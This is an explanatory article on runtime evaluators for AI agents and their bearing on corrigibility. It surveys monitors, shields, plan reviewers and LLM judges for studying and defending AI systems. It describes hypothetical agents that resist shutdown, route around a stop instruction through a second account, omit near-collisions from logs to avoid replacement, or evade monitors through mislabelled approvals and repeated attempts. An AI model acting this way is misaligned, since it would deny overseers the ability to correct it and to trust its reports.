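# Runtime evaluators for AI agents and their effect on corrigibility

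## What corrigibility requires and what a runtime evaluator does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. A runtime evaluator is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes against what its designers intended before the action takes effect, and can allow it, block it or refer it to a person. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced this notion in the workshop paper *Corrigibility*.

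Runtime evaluators are already ordinary software. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made this mode the default on several subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Corrigibility has proved much harder to build. Whether adding an evaluator to an agent makes the agent corrigible depends a good deal on what "corrigible" means.

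### Why most goals give a reason to resist correction

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a survival instinct. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent picks whichever action best serves its goal, and the goal is something as mundane as delivering a file. The agent will usually serve that goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to favor actions that make shutdown less likely.

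An agent has reason to resist being stopped when doing so raises the value it expects, measured by its own goal. Let V be that expected value if it keeps running, and W the expected value if someone stops it. A precaution that lowers the chance of a stop by δ but uses up c of that value is worth taking whenever δ(V − W) > c. Suppose an agent values a finished job at 100 and a half-finished one at 40, and faces a one-in-ten chance of interruption. It gains from any precaution that removes the risk and uses up less than 6 units of value. Soares and colleagues prove a fuller version of this result, in which the precaution might be deceiving the programmers or physically keeping them from the shutdown button.

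Changing the goal raises the same difficulty. An agent that maximises some quantity U has a reason to prevent a programmer from giving it a different goal, because less U would probably result. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it still judges the replacement by how much U it would produce. Yet developers have ordinary reasons for wanting such changes. According to Hudson, they may have specified the wrong goal, training may have failed to instil the right one, or what they want may have changed since, perhaps because of something the AI told them.

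Some agent designs would not resist shutdown. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, discusses an agent whose goal is its own shutdown, and which would press its off-button if it had access to it. Christiano (2017), in a blog post also called *Corrigibility*, describes agents that act on their overseer's present preferences. The overseer normally prefers that the off-button work, so the agent turns off. In the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model, an agent that is unsure what a person wants can treat a request to shut down as information about what they want. Resistance is still not easy to avoid. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so has drawbacks.

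Adding a shutdown button does not by itself make an agent corrigible. Arbital's *Utility indifference* observes that a function that suspends the agent works as long as the agent cannot alter it, but an agent that could modify its own code would have a reason to remove the function. Soares and colleagues accept that simple programs shut down on command without trouble. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or persuading someone not to use it. These arguments concern goal-maximisers, and experiments are needed to establish how closely today's language-model agents resemble them.

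### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues studied the problem in miniature. Their model agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things might go. They asked what this function would have to be like for the agent to count as corrigible, and arrived at five requirements. In plain words:

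1. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to bring about its pressing.
4. The agent has a reason to build helpers or successors only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

These requirements all concern what the agent has reason to do, so an agent that leaves the button alone only because it is out of reach does not satisfy them.

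The clause about the agent causing its own shutdown is there because a developer might try to get the agent to comply by rewarding shutdown. If the reward is too small, the agent still does better by resisting, but if it is too large, the agent does better switched off than working and might do something alarming to make the programmers press the button. One proposal, utility indifference, tries to make the agent value shutdown and continued operation exactly equally. In the form that Soares and colleagues examined, however, the agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make machinery under its control respond to a stop command. Their paper offers no solution that meets all five requirements.

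The paper also gives a looser definition that requires more in some respects. Under it, a corrigible agent does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Christiano uses the word even more broadly, for an AI that keeps people informed, helps them find and correct their mistakes, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

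### The propose-check-execute loop

A runtime evaluator's role is easier to define. In this section, the proposing agent is the component that chooses actions, and h is the history so far, which consists of the instructions people have given, the actions the agent has taken and the results of those actions. The loop runs as follows.

1. The proposing agent submits an action a.
2. The evaluator returns a verdict E(h, a), which is allow, block or ask.
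3. Other machinery executes a if the verdict is allow. If the verdict is ask, it waits for a person and executes a only with that person's approval.
4. The outcome, or the news of a refusal, becomes part of h, and the proposing agent chooses again.

The evaluator needs a standard to reach a verdict, such as the rules, text or learned model that it uses to represent the designers' intentions. It also needs the history, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. *ActGov* (2026), which describes an evaluator for language-model agents, gives the example of a value that the agent passes to a tool, which may be benign if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. ActGov's evaluator permits an action only if the action is within the minimum permissions for the task and violates no security policy.

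Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version of the loop. Claude Code used to rely on users for approval, and they accepted 93% of requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and judges each command that reaches it before the command runs. If it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. Other systems involve the user from the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys products in which users write rules that sort actions into ask, allow and deny. Erez Firt has proposed a broadly similar controller specifically as a way to achieve corrigibility.

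A runtime evaluator can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, and *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect in the world. Some actions skip the check by design. For example, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files inside the user's project without sending those actions to the classifier.

A runtime evaluator differs from a reward model, although both judge what an agent does. A reward model scores the agent's outputs during training, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the agent's parameters and so change its later behaviour. A runtime evaluator rules on a single action and leaves the parameters unchanged. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents its evaluator as a complement to such training, an external check that needs no retraining and catches mistakes the trained model still makes. A developer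 can also feed an evaluator's verdicts back into training, using it as a reward model as well. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that using a monitor this way could lead the system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

An audit happens later than a runtime check. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an office agent about to send an email. A runtime check intercepts the message, compares it with the company's data-handling policy and, if the company wishes, holds it for approval. It also writes a signed record of the decision, which later helps an auditor reconstruct events, but by then any email that the check allowed has already been sent.

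### Three meanings of "more corrigible"

Suppose a manager asks an office assistant agent to email 200 clients that their contracts are moving to a new supplier, and to archive each old contract as it goes. After 100 emails, the manager tells it to stop. Training gave the agent a goal that amounts to finishing the mailing, and the developers added an evaluator that blocks outgoing email after a stop instruction.

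The remaining emails do not go out, which usefully spares 100 clients a notice that the manager no longer wants to send. This is a blocking effect, meaning that the whole system (the agent, the evaluator and the machinery that executes actions) carries out fewer actions that resist correction, whatever the agent is inclined to do.

The agent's own reasons may be unchanged. It still scores a completed mailing above an incomplete one, and it may propose the next email, or a script that sends the rest through another account. An incentive effect would be a change in those reasons or in the agent's learned tendency to accept a stop. A rule against one form of resistance can redirect the resistance without weakening it. Hudson illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent heading for a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such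 requests. Without any restrictions, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the best plan is to detour to press the disabling button first. The designer could forbid that too, but in a richer environment nobody can list every way of keeping a request from arriving.

System correctability is a separate property, which measures how readily authorised people can stop or change the whole system, including the evaluator. If the developers give the manager a switch that makes the evaluator block everything, correctability increases without necessarily changing the agent's incentives. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a loosely similar control in Claude Code, where users can change the permission mode during a session. But suppose only an administrator in another office can edit the evaluator's standard, and the standard classes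 cancelling a mailing as destructive. The manager may then have to deal with both the agent and the evaluator to cancel a mailing, and the evaluator may be harder to change.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also distinguish stopping a system from having an agent that accepts being stopped. They model the agent's decision to obey and the event of shutdown as separate variables. An agent may decide to obey but fail to stop because helpers it created earlier keep running, or decide to disobey but stop anyway because the person's command cuts the power. Their definition of obedience depends only on whether shutdown occurs, which it must do with probability 1 whenever a person requests it. An evaluator that enforced every stop instruction could help the whole system pass this test even if the agent inside did not accept being stopped, and that agent would still fail the 2015 requirements.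 Carey and Everitt choose the behavioural test partly because it is easier to apply, since it needs no access to the agent's internals.

Researchers disagree about how much the blocking effect is worth on its own. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently clever agent may find a way around limits that looked solid to the people who set them. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, try to train models not to pursue misaligned goals, but also want monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that training fails. They say their approach only needs to work against systems that might plausibly arrive over the next several steps of scaling, not arbitrarily capable ones. These positions conflict less than they seem to,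 because a barrier can protect well against the office assistant and poorly against a far more capable agent. The barrier doesn't show that either agent accepts correction.

Even a perfect block may not produce the stop the manager had in mind. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it first takes down what it has built, it has to stay active for hours or days. The office case is milder, but a hundred clients now believe their supplier is changing, and someone has to send them a correction. If the agent drafts it, an evaluator that blocks all outgoing email will block the correction too.

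### Catching bad actions is not accepting correction

Now suppose the manager changes her mind about the whole plan. She cancels the switch and asks the agent to restore the old contracts. The standard, which the developers wrote when the project began, requires that every client hear about the new supplier and forbids changes to archived contracts. The agent proposes the edits she asked for, and the evaluator blocks them. The agent is corrigible here, but the evaluator correctly enforces a standard that reflects intentions the manager no longer has. Such outdated intentions are the third of Hudson's grounds for changing an agent's goal, and in this case the evaluator keeps the manager from making the change.

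Anthropic encountered a version of this problem when testing its auto-mode classifier. One variant received the agent's commands but none of the user's messages. It let through the smallest share of dangerous actions of the variants tested, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic rejected it in favour of a design that receives the user's messages.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, some policies meet the corrigibility conditions that apply there but do harm on average, while others do good on average but violate at least one of those conditions. The proof shows that such policies exist, not how common they are, but that is enough to show that we can't infer that a system accepts correction from the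 fact that its evaluator prevents harm. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down in exactly the cases where shutdown is better for the user, but the user has no control over it.

Including the user's latest message in the history h fixes the simplest failures, provided that the evaluator's standard gives that message priority. A deeper failure remains if the method for working out what people want is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is built to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would readily learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, an evaluator with a fixed method of interpretation could revise its verdicts as evidence comes in and still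 block any attempt to revise the method.

If the standard is open to change, the proposing agent might change it too. Anthropic's default rules stop Claude Code from modifying its own permission settings, because an agent could otherwise give itself more freedom. But a manager who wants different settings may well ask the agent to make the edit. The proposed action a is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to determine from h who asked for it and whether that person had the authority to ask.

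## Architectures that check each proposed action

Erez Firt's *Addressing corrigibility in near-future AI systems* (2024) proposes a corrigible software architecture, whereas most corrigibility researchers look for a goal that gives an agent no reason to resist correction. Firt argues that designers are unlikely to get a complex utility function right the first time, and even less likely to as agents become more capable, so people will need to be able to step in.

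Firt's design concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour the ones that earn more reward. People usually call the trained program the agent, but Firt treats it as a "solver", a replaceable part that works on the problems it receives, and puts a controller above it. The agent is then the whole system, which has to accept correction.

### A boat that never finishes the race

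Firt's example is CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that they and their colleagues had trained to play it. Human players understand that the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent learned to collect points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

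Suppose a controller checks each action this solver proposes against the standard that the boat should finish the course. The solver proposes a left turn, and the controller receives it along with the boat's position and the history of the race. Racing boats often turn left, so the controller allows the turn, and it has no better grounds to refuse the next one. No single command in the lagoon violates the standard, so the controller can detect the failure only by using the history to compare the boat's progress along the course with the time elapsed.

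Blocking a command at that point achieves little. The boat needs constant steering, so if the controller refuses the left turn, the solver will submit the command that ranks next by points, which probably also leads back to the targets. Being able to replace the solver helps much more. A controller based on Firt's design could switch to another solver, perhaps one trained on distance covered, or stop the boat and ask a person.

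The people in charge of the controller can change its standard without retraining any solver. If they want to study how the boat handles in tight circles, they can edit the standard and bring back the first solver. It will head for the lagoon again, because its parameters did not change when it was replaced.

The controller catches the failure only because someone specified that finishing matters. Designers could have rewarded finishing from the start if they had thought of it, but they often notice such an omission only after watching the agent work. A controller lets them act on it immediately. If they never notice, and the controller also measures success by points, it will approve every lap the agent makes around the lagoon.

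### Reviewing the plan before the first step

Agents built on language models can write out their plans, so a checker can read a plan before the agent acts on it. Seth Herd proposed such a check in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023). At the time, the best-known agent of this kind was AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model in pursuit of a goal.

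In Herd's scheme, the reviewer is a fresh instance of a language model, without the conversation that produced the plan. It receives a description of the plan and the goals the plan should serve. Those goals can include safety instructions, such as checking with the user before spending more than a certain sum or doing anything that might take the agent out of the user's control. Herd compares the reviewer to a newcomer who assesses a committee's proposal without having been influenced by its discussions. The plan description may still carry a bias or a planted instruction.

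The review follows a script that prompts a language model to describe how the plan could fail and what its worst possible side effect is. Other instances of the model estimate how likely each outcome is, and ordinary code averages the estimates. The system can then revise the plan with the dangers listed in the prompt, or consult a person when the possible consequences are too severe and too likely. Whoever writes the script and sets the thresholds controls the standard, and can change much of it by editing the plain-English prompts.

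A reviewer that knew the goal was to win the race would easily reject a plan to circle the lagoon collecting targets. But it might well approve a plan to "collect targets on the way round", and the agent could then circle the lagoon anyway. Because the agent may not follow an approved plan, the system still needs to check each action as well as the plan.

Herd argues that to cause harm deliberately, one instance would have to outsmart a system of other instances. This is less reassuring if the instances are all copies of one model with the same blind spots. He suggests using several different models to make collusion harder. He also points out that an agent without further reinforcement learning is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewers. Developers now routinely train agents with reinforcement learning, so fewer systems meet that condition.

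Herd does not think internal review makes an agent trustworthy enough to run autonomously. An agent that faithfully pursues its goals may still interpret them differently from the people who set them, so he also wants external review and corrigibility. His reviewers can help with corrigibility only if it is one of the goals they check the plan against, and he considers it the most important one to include.

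### Separating what is permitted from what is useful

Herd uses language models both to plan and to review. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, assign these jobs to different kinds of software. GRACE, their architecture, has three modules:

- The moral module reads the situation and works out which types of action are permissible, using explicit logical rules.
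- The decision-making module contains the original agent. It receives the list of permissible types and proposes a specific action that serves its goal.
- The guard checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permissible type. If not, it blocks the action, and it may ask for another or suggest one.

The decision-making module is the proposing agent, and the other two modules form the evaluator. They work with types of action because moral rules seldom concern single operations. For example, "Protect the patient's privacy" describes a course of behaviour, and dialling a particular number may or may not be compatible with it. The guard has to decide whether each action is compatible in its context. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings it can decide this only probabilistically.

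The moral module's standard is a set of defaults, which are rules that make a certain kind of fact a reason for a certain type of action. A priority order settles some of the conflicts between them. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. Its defaults are to protect sensitive data and, with higher priority, to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the default on sensitive data applies, and it covers the patient's location, so the agent does nothing. The guard does not intervene, because doing nothing protects the location.

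The moral advisor then intervenes. The advisor may be a user, an expert committee or some other source of guidance, and has final authority over the standard. It says that staying idle was wrong and that the agent should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this reason as a default and ranks it above privacy.

Later, a patient sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The defaults now support both reporting the risk and respecting the patient's wish, and the priority order does not rank them, so the moral module passes on both options as permissible. In this case, the hardest in the example, the evaluator leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which it is supposed to restrain and which may take its own objective into account. The guard can still reject a call for help if the number is not an emergency number, but it would also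 let the agent respect the wish and do nothing.

GRACE does offer a way to correct outdated standards, like the one that kept the office manager from restoring her old contracts. If she is the moral advisor, she can explain why the block was wrong, and the module will revise its defaults. If the advisor is a committee that meets once a month, she has to wait for its next meeting. An advisor can also add rules in advance, but case-by-case feedback comes only after the advisor notices a mistake.

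The therapist example is a thought experiment, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how reliably they work. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are still developing the full architecture and plan to test it afterwards.

### Testing the agent instead of the action

A checker can also examine an agent when no real action is pending. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue for this in *The "big red button" is too late* (2018). Other researchers had proposed an emergency button that would let operators interrupt an AI system without teaching it to treat interruptions as a threat. Arnold and Scheutz object that such a button matters only once the system has gone wrong, when operators might not be able to press it in time.

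One proposed architecture includes an "ethical core", which generates scenarios and runs them in a simulated world. While the system is in service, the core tests the system's decisions in these scenarios and looks for deviant behaviour. The operators can then diagnose the error before a similar situation comes up in reality. The system must not learn that the core exists, so the designers have to control what the system remembers and make the scenarios convincing. The designers also decide what counts as deviant.

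Such tests could examine corrigibility directly. A tester could give the office assistant a simulated mailing, tell it to stop after 100 emails, and leave it with access to a second email account. If the assistant uses that account to send the rest, the developers learn that it tends to work around a stop instruction. An evaluator that checks real actions might block the same attempt, but the developers would learn of the tendency only after the assistant had tried to email real clients.

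A good test result is weaker evidence than a bad one. It covers only the scenarios that the core generated, and it means little if the agent can tell a simulation from reality. A capable agent may notice small inconsistencies, so the designers have to keep making the simulations more convincing. Tests also do not block real actions, so an agent that passes every scenario may still send a harmful email the next day. Continual testing therefore works better as an addition to runtime checks than as a replacement.

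### Does the solver still have a reason to resist?

Firt's controller can take a task away from a solver, which makes the whole system easier to correct. It is less clear that the solver ends up "without having adverse incentives", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Corrigibility in AI systems* requires of a corrigible system.

There is a good case that turning an agent into a solver removes its reason to resist being stopped. A precaution against being stopped is worth taking only if δ(V − W) > c, where δ is the reduction in the chance of a stop, V is the value the agent expects if it continues, W is the value it expects if it is replaced, and c is the value it gives up to take the precaution. A solver that can only steer a boat in a game has no action that affects the controller, so δ is zero. For a solver that receives one problem, returns one answer and cares about nothing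 afterwards, V equals W. In both cases the precaution gains nothing. A car's route-finding routine has no reason to resist an update, and perhaps a capable system could consist largely of such routines, with only the controller keeping track of the larger goal.

However, the controller did not cause any of this. The original CoastRunners agent had no controller above it and still had no reason to resist shutdown, because it could only play the game. Both examples depend on how narrow the solver's actions or concerns are, and a program is not narrow just because it is called a solver.

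Suppose instead that a solver manages a delivery company's boats and chooses actions to maximize deliveries over the coming year. It expects 1,000 deliveries if it stays in charge and 600 if the controller replaces it with a more cautious solver. Leaving some near-collisions out of the log that the controller reads would lower the chance of replacement by five percentage points, but would also mean ten fewer deliveries. The lower chance of replacement adds 0.05 × 400, or 20, expected deliveries, for a net gain of ten. The solver therefore has a reason to leave out the near-collisions, even though the whole system is now officially the agent.

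A defender of Firt could reply that a good enough controller changes this calculation. If the controller checks the log against independent sensors and always catches an omission, leaving out the near-collisions no longer reduces the chance of replacement (δ = 0), and a solver that understands this has no reason to omit them. So a controller can affect a solver's reasons and not only its power, contrary to the objection. But the solver still expects 400 more deliveries if it stays in charge, so its reason to resist returns as soon as it finds a method that the controller misses.

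Relocating agency can involve narrowing what a solver can do or care about, which may leave it with no reason to resist. It can also involve putting a controller above a solver that has broad abilities and long-term goals. This takes away some of the solver's power, but it removes the solver's reason to resist only where resistance would fail. GRACE mostly makes the second kind of change. Jahn and colleagues want it to contain agents of virtually any design without modifying the core agent, so that agent presumably still wants whatever it wanted before.

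If the whole system is the agent, it also matters whether the whole system has a reason to resist. A controller that applies fixed rules during a race does not plan ahead and gains nothing by staying switched on, but one that chooses solvers to win the most races over a season has a long-term goal of its own, so the inequality applies to it as it did to the solver. It could, for instance, favour solvers whose logs make the owners less likely to intervene. Moving agency up to the controller is safer when the controller is simple, but a simple controller may also be the easiest for a capable solver to get around.

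Firt limits his claim to systems based on known or near-future technology. Within that limit, the claim is easy to accept for a boat-racing solver but harder to accept for today's language-model agents. Claude Code resembles the delivery manager more than the boat, both in the range of things it can do and in what it can learn about the component that checks it. Its architecture does not show whether it also has long-term goals that give it a reason to resist.

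### The corrigibility tax

Restrictions that keep a system correctable usually make it less useful. Some writers on AI safety call this loss a corrigibility tax. It is one kind of alignment tax, the general term for the added expense or lost performance that comes from making a system safer.

An evaluator that rarely blocks harmless actions can still interrupt most long jobs. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and a job takes 200 harmless actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a wrongful block is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Each interruption takes up time from the agent or from a person.

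Restrictions can also rule out useful plans. Consider an agent that plans by predicting where each possible action would lead, predicting again from there, and occasionally carrying out an action to see whether its predictions hold. To keep it correctable, its developers might impose three conditions:

- The agent may not carry out any action until it has finished planning. This deprives it of the observations that would have kept its predictions accurate.
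- The predicted effects of a plan on the world must stay below a certain limit. This excludes some ambitious plans that people would have welcomed.
- The predicted results must remain acceptable if someone switches the system off partway through. This excludes any task that needs constant attention until the end, such as landing an aircraft.

The size of the tax depends on how one measures usefulness. If the CoastRunners controller brings in a solver that races like a human player, the score falls by about a sixth. That is a serious loss by the solver's own measure, but no loss to anyone who wanted the boat to finish. A fair estimate of the tax has to count only what people wanted from the system, which is harder to measure than points. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how much GRACE reduces an agent's performance and how much computation it adds, but have not yet done so.

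Herd expects his proposal to add little overhead. Developers will already have a reason to review plans, since they want to know whether a plan is likely to work, and they can check safety in the same review. He concedes that they will also be under pressure to avoid a process that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. Better training could add to this pressure. If the underlying model seldom proposes anything harmful, its developers have less day-to-day need for a reviewer, and may drop one that would have caught a rare harmful proposal.

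Hudson claims that nearly any goal has a corrigible version that does not sacrifice performance. If he is right, developers may be able to change an agent's goal without making the agent less useful. A runtime evaluator would still take time to check each action and would sometimes block one it should allow.

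## How an evaluator turns intentions into a verdict

The standard an evaluator applies largely determines how long it takes and how often it blocks actions it should allow. Designers start with an intention, such as "no more emails to clients once the manager says stop", and must turn it into a standard the evaluator can use to judge a particular action. They can write formal rules, describe the intention in ordinary language for a language model to apply, or define harm as an event and have the evaluator put an upper bound on its probability.

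| Standard | Input | Computation | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | The record of events and the proposed action | A program checks whether the action would break a rule | A verdict, always the same for the same record | No breach of the rules as written, if the record and any model of the world are accurate |
| Written intentions | A text, the history and the proposed action | A language model judges whether the action fits the text | A verdict, often with a reason | None, though testers can measure error rates |
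| Probability bound | Competing hypotheses, past observations and the proposed action | The evaluator finds the highest risk under any plausible hypothesis | A number to compare with a threshold | With a chosen probability, the true risk is no higher than this number, if the true hypothesis is among those considered |

### Rules that a program can check

Runtime verification means checking a system against a precise property while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's events as they occur and reports or prevents violations. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts this with proving a system correct before deployment, which typically requires a complete and accurate model of the system. A monitor for a language-model agent can check the agent's actions without examining the language model's reasoning.

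Many useful rules concern the order of events. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use rules of this form:

always, for every object o: destructive(o) → at some earlier time, approved(o)

The monitor has to translate the agent's raw tool calls into terms such as "destructive" and "approved", and it can get this translation wrong. In one recorded run from a collection of attacks, an agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something, which was the harmful step. The monitor ignored the search and the reading, counted the confirmation call as an approval because of its keywords, and raised no alarm at the deletion. Its logic worked correctly on a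 false input, because it had treated the agent's own call as someone else's approval.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Suppose a rule requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the automaton reaches a failure state and the evaluator blocks the call before it runs. The agent receives the name of the rule and a short explanation. Designers can also have the evaluator redirect the agent to a safer action or refer the case to a person.

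A gate of this kind comes with a proof, but the proof has conditions. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, shows that the completed actions never break the rules if four things are true:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the gate.
- The system handles actions one at a time, so that the gate checks each one against what has actually happened.
- The gate rejects every action that would break a rule.
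- If the gate rejects an action or fails to reach a verdict, the action does not go ahead.

If the monitor rejects every bad action, the record never breaks a rule, because an empty record breaks no rule, a blocked action adds nothing to it, and a released action has passed the check. The main difficulty is rejecting every bad action, because this depends on what the monitor can see. If two histories look identical to the monitor but call for different verdicts, it can't get both right. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent needs approval for an incident before sending out a report on that incident. When events were labeled by incident, the monitor blocked a report on incident B that followed an approval for incident A. Without the labels, it let the report through.

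### Shields that plan ahead

A monitor that compares an action only with the record so far may detect danger too late. A car moving too fast to stop before a cliff edge has not yet broken a rule against falling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with an evaluator called a shield, which is built by computing in advance which situations still leave a safe course of action.

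Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The designers also supply a simplified model of the tank, in which between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres could flow in before it was allowed to close the valve again, and the tank would be full. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank's capacity is 100.

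The limit comes from treating the problem as a game that the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The agent chooses actions, and the environment can respond with any outcome that the model permits. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid losing, no matter what the environment does. At runtime, the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome leads to one of these states. The water tank game has 602 states.

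Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never breaks the rules, and that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both results hold only while the real environment fits the model. If the water pressure rose and 3 litres flowed in each second, a valve opened at 93 litres would let in 9 before it could close, and the tank would overflow even though the proof is correct. For the office assistant, the designers would need a model of what can follow from each email, script and change of permissions, which is far harder to write than a model of a tank.

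### Predicting that a run will become unsafe

Designers who can't write down a model may be able to learn one from past runs. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated household robots and self-driving cars. Its system, ProbGuard, describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%.

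These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ. If θ is 0.9 and the probability is 0.86, ProbGuard intervenes even though nothing unsafe has happened. It can block the agent by halting it, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and leave the decision to the agent.

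The results depend heavily on the threshold, θ. In the driving tests, a θ of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe runs, and warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. Raising θ to 0.5 made some warnings earlier but caused false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios, and a θ of 0.7 caused them in every safe scenario. The household robot behaved unsafely in about 41% of cases without ProbGuard. Halting at a θ of 0.9 cut this to under 3%, but also cut the share of completed tasks from 59% to 10%.

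Each check of the car took about 100 milliseconds. For the household robot, calculating the probability from scratch took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. The chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up, which cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with enough past runs, the calculated probability is likely to be close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, their strongest guarantee for the household robot would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They used only 30 per task, so their results show that the method can be useful in practice, but the guarantee does not apply to them. More runs would not fix a badly chosen set of facts. If the danger depends on how long the stove has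 been on and the facts leave out time, the model calculates the same probability after one minute as after one hour.

### Asking a language model

Formal rules work poorly when the verdict depends on what text means. Suppose the manager tells the office assistant, "Let's hold off on the rest for now." A monitor that searches for the word "stop" will miss the instruction. A monitor that checks only outgoing email will allow a calendar invitation that tells the remaining clients about their new supplier. Kekatos and colleagues say their method cannot judge the meaning of free text. Xiao and colleagues found that the unsafe behaviour their rules missed in one set of records also depended on meaning, which a fixed check of tool calls could not determine.

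A language model can apply the designers' intentions as they wrote them, which is how Claude Code's classifier and Herd's plan reviewers work. Designers can write "do not contact the remaining clients by any means" without listing the means, and a capable model will probably recognise the calendar invitation as a violation. The model can also apply an instruction to a tool built after the designers wrote it.

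This wider coverage means giving up the proof. Ferrando notes that language models invent things, misread context and give no formal guarantees about their output. The judging model may give the same action different verdicts on different occasions, which makes it hard to find out why an action was allowed. An email the agent has read may also contain a sentence written to influence the judging model, whereas a rule that limits refunds to $42 blocks a $50 refund however persuasive the case for it.

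A judging model is also slower. Xiao and colleagues compared their automata with a second language model that checked each call against a written procedure. The language model typically added 1.34 seconds to a task, compared with 0.135 seconds for the automata. It also blocked much more of what the procedure allowed. The comparison somewhat favours the automata, because the procedures consisted of explicit conditions that translate easily into rules. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software their system builds on.

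Testing can replace part of the lost guarantee. If a judge catches all 300 dangerous actions in a random sample, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of actions of that kind. But they learn little from this about an agent that keeps trying new actions until one gets through, because its actions aren't a random sample from the population they tested.

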